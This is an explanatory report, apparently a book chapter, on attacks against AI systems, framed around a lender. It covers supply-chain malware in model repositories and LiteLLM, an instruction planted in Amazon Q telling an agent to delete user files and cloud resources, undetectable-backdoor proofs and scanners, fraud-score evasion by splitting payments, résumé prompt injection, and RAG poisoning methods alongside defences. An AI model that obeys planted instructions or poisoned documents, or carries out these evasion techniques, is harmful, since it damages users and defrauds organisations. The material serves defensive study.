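On 7 May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer discovered a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and delivered malware through a loading script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the repository's description copied the real one almost word for word, except that it told users to run the script. The script displayed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested a file-integrity check. This function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without any message.

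The attacker kept the command outside the repository and could change it at any time without editing any file that Hugging Face or a customer might have scanned. The safetensors format would not have prevented the attack, which did not use the weights.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script, and attackers can mislead companies that choose models by popularity by faking these figures.

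HiddenLayer's researchers traced some of the suspicious accounts to six more repositories, which another user had uploaded 13 days earlier with a nearly identical script. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository when HiddenLayer reported it. A day after the discovery, The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries across Hugging Face and ClawHub, a repository of add-on skills for agents.

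### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

Unlike users of the fake Privacy Filter, who chose to download it, many victims of the LiteLLM attack in March 2026 had never heard of the package that infected their systems.

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program switch between different suppliers' language models. It often has access to a company's passwords for those suppliers, which makes it a valuable target. The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a program that companies use to scan their own software for security flaws. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces it to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from Trivy's automated build system. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Aqua explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain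 attacks* (2026) that an intruder with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials as the company issued them.

On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used this remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. On 24 March the attackers put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. Accounts differ on how they did this. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a suspected takeover of a maintainer's PyPI account, which would have let the attackers upload the packages directly and bypass the project's usual release process. The public source code stayed clean, so customers could not have discovered the tampering by reviewing it.

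The second version, uploaded 13 minutes after the first, ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys to AI services and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's.

The malware was discovered because the attackers made an error. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) describes how the package reached one of the company's machines through a code editor plugin that needed LiteLLM. Because the malware used Python, each copy started another until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated, and FutureSearch alerted PyPI. SOCRadar's analysts think the malware would otherwise have stayed on PyPI for considerably longer.

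### How many organisations LiteLLM exposed

Published figures differ on how long the packages were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures probably deserve the most weight because it runs the registry, but it does not explain the difference.

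PyPI also estimated how many users were installing whatever version was newest. Programmers normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. During the attack, the malicious versions were downloaded about 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute, a little under half the normal rate. For the remaining installations, users must have specified an older version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM had a similar weakness, because they allowed the malicious versions.

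Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one company's build system can install the same package hundreds of times a day. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK, which reconstructed it from stolen files and cautioned that it needs independent verification. Most of these organisations were probably exposed through Trivy rather than LiteLLM, the package named in the headline. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of them and found that 2,085, or 95%, appeared in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed.

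At least one AI company has confirmed harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which provides training data to AI developers, suffered a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, but a victim has an obvious reason to stress how many others were affected.

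### Plain English as malware in Amazon Q

An earlier attack used written instructions rather than a malicious program. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add the instructions to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs inside a popular code editor. They were for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included them in an official release of the extension, which had nearly a million installations.

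Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the added code from running and that no customer's systems were affected. It credited outside researchers with reporting the problem, withdrew the release and replaced the stolen credentials. The installation count is therefore an upper limit on exposure, and there was no known damage. The case still shows a gap in the usual checks, because software that searches for known malware may miss instructions written in plain English, which are dangerous only when an AI agent with the tools to carry them out reads them.

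### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

In all three cases the attackers used code or text and left the weights alone. A reviewer who knew where to look could have read the evidence. A backdoor in the weights, whether from poisoned data or from edits to the finished model, leaves nothing comparable to read, so testers have to make the model misbehave to find it.

Suppose a random test input contains the trigger with probability p. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test contains the trigger is therefore

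1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a billion and the lender runs a million tests, the chance is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the lender would need about 3/p tests, or three billion, which would take 35 days at 1,000 tests per second. For the five-word trigger in the earlier example, p would be about 3 × 10^−24, so reaching a 95% chance would not be feasible.

The formula slightly overstates the tester's chance of finding a backdoor, because it counts a test as successful whenever the trigger appears, even if nobody notices the model's response. If the backdoor makes an agent approve one loan it should have refused, a tester could look at the result and see nothing odd.

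But p also depends on whose inputs the tester uses. A supplier's standard tests might never include the file path that triggered Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, even if the targeted company's staff type it every day. If one in 10,000 of the lender's real requests contained the trigger, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Replaying old requests on an isolated copy of the system is therefore a better test than a much larger set of random questions, at least for a trigger meant to go off in ordinary work. It would not catch a trigger that an attacker plans to send later.

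### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

More testing cannot solve the problem in general. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient method will detect. "Efficient" here means that the method's running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the size of the problem, which excludes methods that would take impractically long.

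Their first construction uses digital signatures and works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A contractor training the lender's fraud model could add a hidden check that reads the least important digits of an application, such as the cents in the stated income and rent. If those digits form a valid signature of the rest of the application, the model passes it. Otherwise, the model scores it normally. Anyone with the contractor's secret key could then adjust the cents on a fraudulent application so that it passes.

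An auditor who can only submit applications could not feasibly find one on which the honest and backdoored models differ, because that would require forging a signature without the key. Even an auditor who obtained several of the fraudulent applications could not use them to make new ones. This proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of online banking also depends on. However, an auditor who could inspect the model itself might find the signature check.

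The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works on a simpler kind of model, whose training begins by drawing random numbers from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, then trains the model normally. A small change to an input along that pattern reverses the model's decision. Telling the two sets of random numbers apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and that is related to the lattice problems used in some newer encryption methods.

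The two proofs rule out a universal scanner that certifies any model as clean, but they do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The second proof covers a narrow family of models and does not extend to the large language models that companies buy. Both assume that the attacker controls training, which fits a dishonest supplier better than a stranger who plants comments on web pages. They also concern only detection, so a customer might still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it.

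### What a backdoor scanner can find

Detection can still work against attackers who do not use such constructions. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner for language models that relies on side effects of ordinary backdoor training. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so these fragments may contain the trigger. The scanner then feeds candidate phrases back to the model and measures how it reacts. A language model's attention mechanism determines how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. When a trigger is present, its words attend mostly to one another, and the model's output becomes unusually predictable. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger, or an approximate version of it,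 often activates the backdoor. This makes the search easier than the calculation for an exact five-word trigger suggests.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported a low rate of false alarms. The scanner needs the weights, so the lender could use it on a downloaded model but not on one it rents. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, so it should work well on the agent backdoor that always downloads the same script. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, different each time, would be harder to find. The poem-writing attack in *PoisonForge* would also be hard to find, because its trigger was a kind of task and had no fixed wording to recover.

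When backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Microsoft's approach reduces this problem because it produces a candidate trigger that an engineer can try in a few minutes. A clean scan is harder to act on, because it lowers the odds that the model has the kinds of backdoor the scanner was built to find but gives little information about other kinds.

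### What a signature proves

Before installing anything, a company can also choose safetensors files and refuse models that need a loading script, which would block both the pickle attack and the fake Privacy Filter. If the lender needs a model that comes with a script, an engineer can first run it on an isolated machine with no internet connection and no stored passwords. The fake Privacy Filter could not have fetched its command there, and there would have been nothing for LiteLLM's malware to steal.

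Model signing, which works like the signing of training data, helps protect against impersonation. An engineer who insisted on OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake repository. But a signature proves only where a model came from. If a supplier unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature will be valid even though the model has a backdoor.

A signature proves even less when attackers control the release process. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces long-lived passwords with ones that expire quickly and lets users see whether a release came through the normal channel. Attackers compromised the project again in October 2026. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used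 stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve malicious packages. *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (Socket, 2026) reports malware in version 1.107.0 on PyPI and in the Docker images, which the March attack had not affected. If a project automatically signs whatever its maintainers approve, an attacker who can approve a release also gets a genuine signature for it.

### Component lists and pinned versions

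A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software, would have helped the lender most after the March attack became public. With a complete list, the lender could have searched for LiteLLM and known within minutes which systems to check. The list can identify version 1.82.8, but it can't show that the version is malicious until someone else discovers that. An AI bill of materials is a similar list for models, and may record the base model, the datasets and any later fine-tuning.

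Many lists are also incomplete. Government staff complained to Hamer and colleagues that different tools produce different lists for the same software. Lists typically cover a single component and leave out indirect dependencies, the packages that its own packages depend on. LiteLLM reached FutureSearch as an indirect dependency. Participants also wanted a way to mark entries as redacted or unknown, so that gaps would at least be visible. For a language model, the largest gap would often be the training data.

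Pinning prevents surprise updates by restricting the installer to a particular version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in March because its developers had pinned its components. However, an attacker can sometimes redirect a version's label to different code. When TeamPCP attacked Trivy, it did this to 76 of the 77 version labels on one of the scanner's tools, so customers who had pinned an old label received malware. PyPI advises developers to also pin the code's hash, which an attacker cannot redirect.

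Pinned software still needs updating, and PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions in March and a malicious release of another package, telnyx, which stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them. If everyone waits, nobody will find malware by installing it, as FutureSearch did when the LiteLLM malware crashed a machine. PyPI relies on security researchers who scan new uploads, but they might take longer to find malware that runs without crashing anything.

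If the lender rents a model, it can ask the supplier for a fixed, dated version instead of the newest one. It can also catch visible changes in the answers by repeating the same test questions when the version changes. But the lender never receives the model's weights, so it cannot hash them and has to trust the supplier that the model is still the same.

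## Gaming models that score, rank and detect

A fraudster can get the answer he wants from a model that hasn't been altered since its supplier delivered it. Hashes and signatures don't help against this kind of attack, called evasion, because the attacker changes only the input.

### How splitting a payment beats a fraud score

Suppose the lender lets customers send payments from their credit lines and screens each payment with a simple score. Each $1,000 adds 0.5 points, a new device adds 2, and the software stops any payment that scores 4 or more. A thief with a stolen password who tries to send $5,000 from his own laptop scores 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, so the software stops it. He then sends two payments of $2,500. Each scores 1.25 + 2 = 3.25, and both go through.

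The lender responds by adding 1 point for a repeat payment within an hour. The second $2,500 payment now scores 4.25 and fails, although the first has already gone through. But a thief who works out the new rule can send $3,500 and then $1,500, for the same $5,000 total. The first payment scores 1.75 + 2 = 3.75, and the second scores 0.75 + 2 + 1 = 3.75, so both pass. If the lender instead scores the total sent within an hour, the thief can wait 61 minutes between payments.

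These changes still help, since a slower theft gives the customer longer to notice. They also block some honest payments, such as those of a customer with a new phone who pays two builders on the same morning. Some fields matter more than others. The thief could send almost $8,000 at once from a familiar device but almost $4,000 from a new one, so taking over the customer's phone would gain him more than any way of splitting the money.

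### Copying a model through its answers

The thief doesn't know the points at first, so he has to probe. If the software only accepts or refuses, he can try an amount in the middle of the range, see which half contains the limit, and repeat. Ten payments, spaced more than an hour apart, would narrow a range of $10,000 to less than $10.

Visible scores make this much faster. Payments of $1,000 and $2,000 from a new device would score 2.5 and 3, which shows that each $1,000 adds 0.5 points. A third payment from a familiar device would show that the other 2 points come from the device. In general, if a score is a weighted sum of d fields, an attacker can work out every weight from d + 1 well-chosen scores. A model made of 800 trees takes far more queries, but the attacker needs only a copy that usually gives the same result. He can then try thousands of inputs on the copy without the lender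 seeing them.

Explanations can reveal more about a model than scores do. If the lender told a refused customer that the amount added 2.5 points and the new device added 2, a single $5,000 payment would reveal both weights. A notice that mentions only the new device reveals less but also gives an honest customer less to check.

Researchers demonstrated this kind of copying in 2019 on an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, which wrote spam scores into the hidden headers of messages. An outsider could collect the scores, use them to build a copycat model, and use that model to write emails that scored better. Proofpoint rated the problem as low severity in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). It objected that the copied engine detected only spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a second engine, which scored mail separately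 for each recipient. Frequent updates should make a copy outdated, but the company gave no test of how quickly. Its main recommendation was to stop the bounce messages that revealed scores to outside senders. Customers could also remove the scores from headers, which gave them less insight into the filter's decisions but did not weaken it.

### Malware that looks harmless to an antivirus model

An antivirus product runs on the customer's own machine, so an attacker can buy a copy and test files in private. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that it could get known malware past Cylance's AI-based antivirus by adding certain strings of text to the files. The malicious code stayed the same, but the model gave more weight to the added text.

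*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested. In Cylance's own tests, it worked on 50%. The attack would take little effort at either rate, though both rates come from tests and don't measure actual infections.

Cylance released a patch within three days and said it had fully fixed the flaw. The company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar tricks. It based this judgment on experience with image-recognition models and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files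 makes evasion harder.

### Videos that pass a face check

Confirmed losses from evasion are rare. Under Huwyler's classification, at most nine of his 133 incidents could have been evasion, though a successful evader looks like an ordinary customer and may never be counted.

Prosecutors in Shanghai described a criminal group that bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market and used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded and blinked. A modified phone then fed these videos to a government identity check instead of live images from its camera. This let the group pass as other people and issue fake tax invoices through a shell company.

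Accounts of the case give similar sums but disagree about what they represent. MITRE (2023), the research organisation behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, cites losses of over $77 million, and the vulnerability database AVID (2023) records that two people fraudulently collected that amount. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). A fake invoice normally saves its buyer only a fraction of its face value in tax, so the loss and the group's income were probably much smaller.

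The face-matching model may have worked correctly, since the videos did show the right faces. The system failed by accepting a prepared video as live, which a more accurate face-matching model would not have fixed. Newer tools make such videos easier to produce. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes a test in which staff at the biometrics company iProov passed remote identity checks with widely available face-swap and virtual-camera software. iProov sells defences against this attack and ran the test in a setting it chose, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it would succeed against a bank.

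Photographs of damaged or returned goods raise the same doubt about where an image came from. Saeri and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer that loses money because fraudsters exploit weaknesses in the vision model it uses to process returned stock. Such a retailer could at least inspect the goods before paying.

### Hidden text in job applications

Some job applicants put text in their résumés that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector over 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, but no commands to a model. Some dated from 2019, when applicants would have been targeting ordinary keyword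 search. The researchers also note that in 2025 some academics used hidden instructions to influence the review of their papers.

The researchers call 1% a conservative lower bound, but their checks show that the true rate could be slightly lower or much higher. About 86% of the detector's flags were correct, which would reduce the rate to 0.9%. The researchers also read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, which would more than triple the total.

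Other companies report widely varying rates. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, while the hiring platform Greenhouse reported 1%, according to Entrepreneur. Different definitions of hidden text may explain part of the gap, because watermarks and design elements can also leave invisible text in a file.

It is also unclear whether more applicants are hiding text in their résumés. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. This appears to be a count of résumés with hidden text, which grew because hireEZ handled many more résumés. The share with hidden text fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0% over the same period.

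For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text changed anyone's chances. Two jobseekers said it got them more interviews, but experts told The Independent that it is usually futile, partly because many recruiters rely on screening questions that it cannot affect.

Experiments show that added text can greatly change a model's ranking. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, one added sentence of praise raised a résumé by 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, because ten equal candidates have an average place of 5.5. A direct order to rank the candidate above everyone else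 raised the résumé by 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini.

In another test, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. When DeepSeek ranked them, less experienced candidates whose résumés contained the instruction rose 6.5 places on average. The bottom five places average eighth, so these candidates typically finished first or second, ahead of people with twice their experience. The researchers' conclusion that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones understates this result.

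Among equally qualified candidates, the advantage from the added text approached zero with DeepSeek once about 80% of résumés contained it. If only 1% of real applicants hide text, most of them are not competing against others who do, though most of them hide keywords, which Baxi and colleagues did not test.

Applicants may be able to game résumé screening without hiding anything. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, varied the wording, structure and polish of résumés while keeping the evidence of competence the same, and found that language models' decisions changed. An applicant could therefore test several truthful versions on a model privately and send the one that does best. An equally good candidate with a badly formatted file might lose out without knowing why.

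### Setting a rule that people will game

Companies cannot treat everyone who polishes an application as an attacker. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting people, and the other sees it and changes his input whenever acceptance is worth more to him than the money or effort the change takes. The first player wants to judge people correctly as they were before they changed anything.

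In their opening example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do better. Suppose owning 100 books separates strong applicants from weak ones, a place is worth $400 to every family, and a book costs $10. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, families with 61 to 99 books will buy enough to reach it, since even 39 books cost only $390. A cutoff of 139 prevents this. A family with 100 books will buy 39 more, but a family with 99 would have to spend $400, the full value of the place, and so gains nothing by buying them. The school again admits exactly the families it wanted, but some of them have had to spend up to $390 on extra books to qualify.

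Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs have this simple form, an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, it is also intractable in general to find a rule that is only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve it.

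The school's bigger practical problem is estimating what each family pays for books. If some families can get books for $2, they will buy up to 199, and no single cutoff works for everyone. Rough estimates may still be useful, because in tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the algorithm outperformed a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong and spammers did little gaming.

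### Whether secrecy protects a model

The school could also keep its rule secret. If no family learned that books matter, a cutoff of 100 would work and nobody would waste money. The lender hides its fraud score for the same reason. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions, but they accept that good accuracy may sometimes depend on it.

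Cryptographers follow a stricter rule, Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is random, so its owner can replace it within minutes of a leak. A fraud score has no key, and the lender can't swap its weights for random ones without losing accuracy, because they reflect how real fraud looks. Kerckhoffs's principle is still a good guide to testing. The lender should find out how much money a thief could take if he knew every rule, and assume that secrecy will only delay him.

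Secrecy can also make decisions worse. Suppose the school sets its cutoff at 139 but doesn't publish it. A family with 100 books may guess that 100 is enough, buy none, and lose a place it should have had. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting difference in error the "price of opacity" and identifies conditions under which it is positive, so that publishing the rule is the better policy. This result concerns rules designed to withstand gaming, so it gives the lender no reason to publish a payment score that a thief can beat with two transfers.

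Disclosure therefore does the least harm when a field is hard to fake. The lender could tell applicants that a record of repaid loans helps them, since the easiest way to get one is to repay loans. Telling them how much weight self-reported savings carry would encourage false figures unless the lender also checked them.

### Checking claims that are easy to fake

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the game. In its example, scaled so that a loan is worth $1,000 to the applicant, a rejected applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential for $600. Faking an asset report costs $200, and faking income costs $300. Anyone caught faking loses the loan and pays a $1,000 penalty, so being caught is $2,000 worse than being accepted.

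If the lender catches 5% of fakes, the risk of being caught adds $100 to the cost of each. Faking assets then costs an expected $300, half the price of the credential, so the applicant cheats. If the lender catches 40%, the risk adds $800 and the applicant earns the credential instead. The break-even rate for assets is 20%, because $200 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $600. Checks let the lender keep using reported assets, which predict repayment among honest applicants but which it might otherwise have to ignore.

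Checks sometimes accuse honest people, so total welfare in the model peaks at the checking rate that just deters cheating and falls beyond it. Applicants respond only to the chance of being caught multiplied by what they would lose, so a lender could also deter cheating by checking rarely and punishing severely. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers this approach, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties. The model assumes that applicants know the checking rates and penalties. It fits an applicant who inflates her savings better than it fits a thief who uses someone else's name and will never face the penalty.

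### Slowing the probing and widening the evidence

The lender can slow down thieves' probing. A limit of three new-device payments per account per day would stretch the ten-payment search to four days, although someone with ten stolen accounts could still finish in one. The lender can also return only an acceptance or refusal, without a score, so that each attempt reveals less. Neither measure works for a product like Cylance's, which attackers can run on their own machines.

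Adversarial training adds correctly labeled evasive inputs to the training data. The lender could take past frauds, split them into smaller payments and label all the pieces as fraud. The model would learn to catch these splits and perhaps similar ones, but it might miss a method that nobody thought to include. The CERT Coordination Center advises developers to test their models with public toolkits that generate evasive inputs, and to keep using traditional rules and malware signatures alongside machine learning.

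Combining detectors helps most when they rely on different evidence. If a malicious file gets past one detector half the time and another 20% of the time, it will get past both 10% of the time if their errors are independent, but this could rise to 20% if both look for the same strings. The kind of evidence also matters, as tests on résumés with hidden text show. Two general-purpose detectors that examined only the words found 7% and 5% of the manipulated résumés, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other. A third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by checking whether a person could see the text, for about $0.0001 per résumé.

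Human reviewers can check borderline cases. If the lender sent every payment that scored between 3 and 4 to an investigator, it would catch both the even split, at 3.25, and the uneven one, at 3.75. If 3% of 10,000 daily payments fell in this range and each took five minutes to review, the lender would need 25 hours of work a day, or about three people. Baxi and colleagues also recommend extra scrutiny near decision thresholds. But a résumé that jumps from eighth place to first is far from any threshold, so reviewers also need to check top-ranked candidates and a random sample of cases that the model passed with confidence.

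Reviewers also need evidence other than the data the model used. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), an AI-written summary in an incident database, describes local government employees in Wenzhou who held up printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock them in. The attendance system accepted the masks, but surveillance cameras recorded the employees holding them.

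## Planting false documents and memories

Someone who gets a false document into a company's files can change the answers a model gives other people, whereas a padded résumé or a split payment changes only how a model judges the attacker's own input. The attacker doesn't need to train the model or have access to it, and the false document can take effect as soon as the search software has indexed it.

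### From a document to an answer

The lender's document assistant splits files into passages, uses a search model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives the language model the passages closest to the employee's question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that if passages are too long, their main point gets lost among other subjects, and if they are too short, a rule may be separated from its exceptions.

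Many systems also use a second model, a reranker, to compare the best candidates with the question more carefully. The language model then receives the top k passages.

Let q be the question, D the collection of passages and E(d) the vector of a passage d. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results:

s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d).

If R(q, D) is the set of the k highest-scoring passages, the answer is

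y = LLM(q, R(q, D)).

This example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones are much longer. Suppose an employee asks for the maximum broker commission, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). The commission policy, which sets a maximum of 2%, has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An old rate sheet at (1, 0) scores 0.80, and a memo about parking at (0, 1) scores 0.60. If k is 2, the model receives the policy and the old rate sheet. The score does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

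### Two conditions for a planted text

Now a broker emails the lender a document that gives the maximum as 3%, and the software files it automatically. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that such a text must meet. If t is the planted text and a* is the answer the attacker wants, they are:

- Retrieval: t is in R(q, D ∪ {t}), so the text ranks among the top k.
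- Generation: LLM(q, R(q, D ∪ {t})) = a*, so the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it.

If the broker's document includes the question an employee is likely to ask, its vector may be very close to the question's and score almost 1.00. The document then ranks first, the policy falls to second and the old rate sheet is no longer retrieved. The broker has met the retrieval condition, but the model receives both the broker's 3% and the policy's 2% and could answer with either. With k = 5 and five such documents, the policy would not be retrieved either, and the model would receive only the 3% figure.

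The broker's document gives the model no orders. Text that does is indirect prompt injection, a separate attack.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues ran a black-box test of this on Natural Questions, a public set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. They planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Five earlier attacks each succeeded less than 70% of the time.

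Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection. A large collection offers little protection, because a planted text competes only with passages on the same subject. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question, and reports that it outperforms earlier attacks.

These experiments assume that the attacker knows the question and can add text to the collection. Both assumptions are realistic at the lender, where any broker can guess that employees will ask about commission. But the 97% figure dates from February 2024 and was measured without any defence, so it is a poor guide to how a current model with some protection would do.

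### Filters that look for signs of tampering

One possible filter flags documents with high perplexity, since text that software has optimised to rank well often reads like gibberish. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) found that this works only on clumsy attacks. Clean documents had an average perplexity of 143, and some machine-optimised ones exceeded 10,000. But malicious documents with the question simply added scored 119 or less, so they looked more natural than the average clean document.

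Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, tried to detect planted text by searching for the question itself, which PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both copy into the text they plant. They also built an attack, CamoDocs, that does not copy the question. It mixes false statements with ordinary material on the subject and alters some words so that the planted texts do not resemble one another too closely. The table gives attack success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under five of the seven defences the researchers tested, using questions from the public HotpotQA set.

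| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove passages that contain the question | 9.2% | 5.9% | 75.5% |
| Have a language model filter the passages | 62.8% | 75.2% | 70.0% |
| Rerank the passages with a second model | 61.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| RobustRAG: answer from each passage separately, then combine | 52.4% | 31.8% | 61.3% |
| TrustRAG: remove tight clusters and passages that conflict with the model's knowledge | 5.6% | 19.4% | 23.9% |

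Searching for the question stops the older attacks but removes almost nothing from CamoDocs, so 75.5% is probably close to the rate with no defence. RobustRAG fails because it assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious, and the researchers planted ten texts per question for both PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs.

CamoDocs was weaker than PoisonedRAG on two other sets of questions. Its average success rate across the seven defences was 25% to 35%, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 46% for PoisonedRAG. The passages CamoDocs alters also read oddly. One describes an album in terms of Skype and Snapchat, which an employee who opened the file would probably notice.

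TrustRAG would suit the lender badly, although it looks like the best defence in the table. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that no model could have learned about in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% the model scored with no documents. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37.2% of questions without documents, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. The lender's commission policy is more like the invented events, because a supplier's model would not have been trained on it.

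### Finding the words that raise a document's rank

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, against irrelevant documents that rank highly because of a few added words. RAGPart cuts each document into, for example, five pieces and computes a vector for each. For each of the ten possible combinations of three pieces, it averages the three vectors and runs a search, then keeps the documents that appear most often across the ten searches. If the added words fall in two of the pieces, nine of the ten combinations contain at least one of those pieces, but only three contain both. The defence works if one such piece in three changes the average too little for the document to rank highly.

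RAGMask hides short stretches of a retrieved document one at a time and recalculates the document's score. If hiding a stretch makes the score drop sharply, RAGMask deletes those words and ranks the document again.

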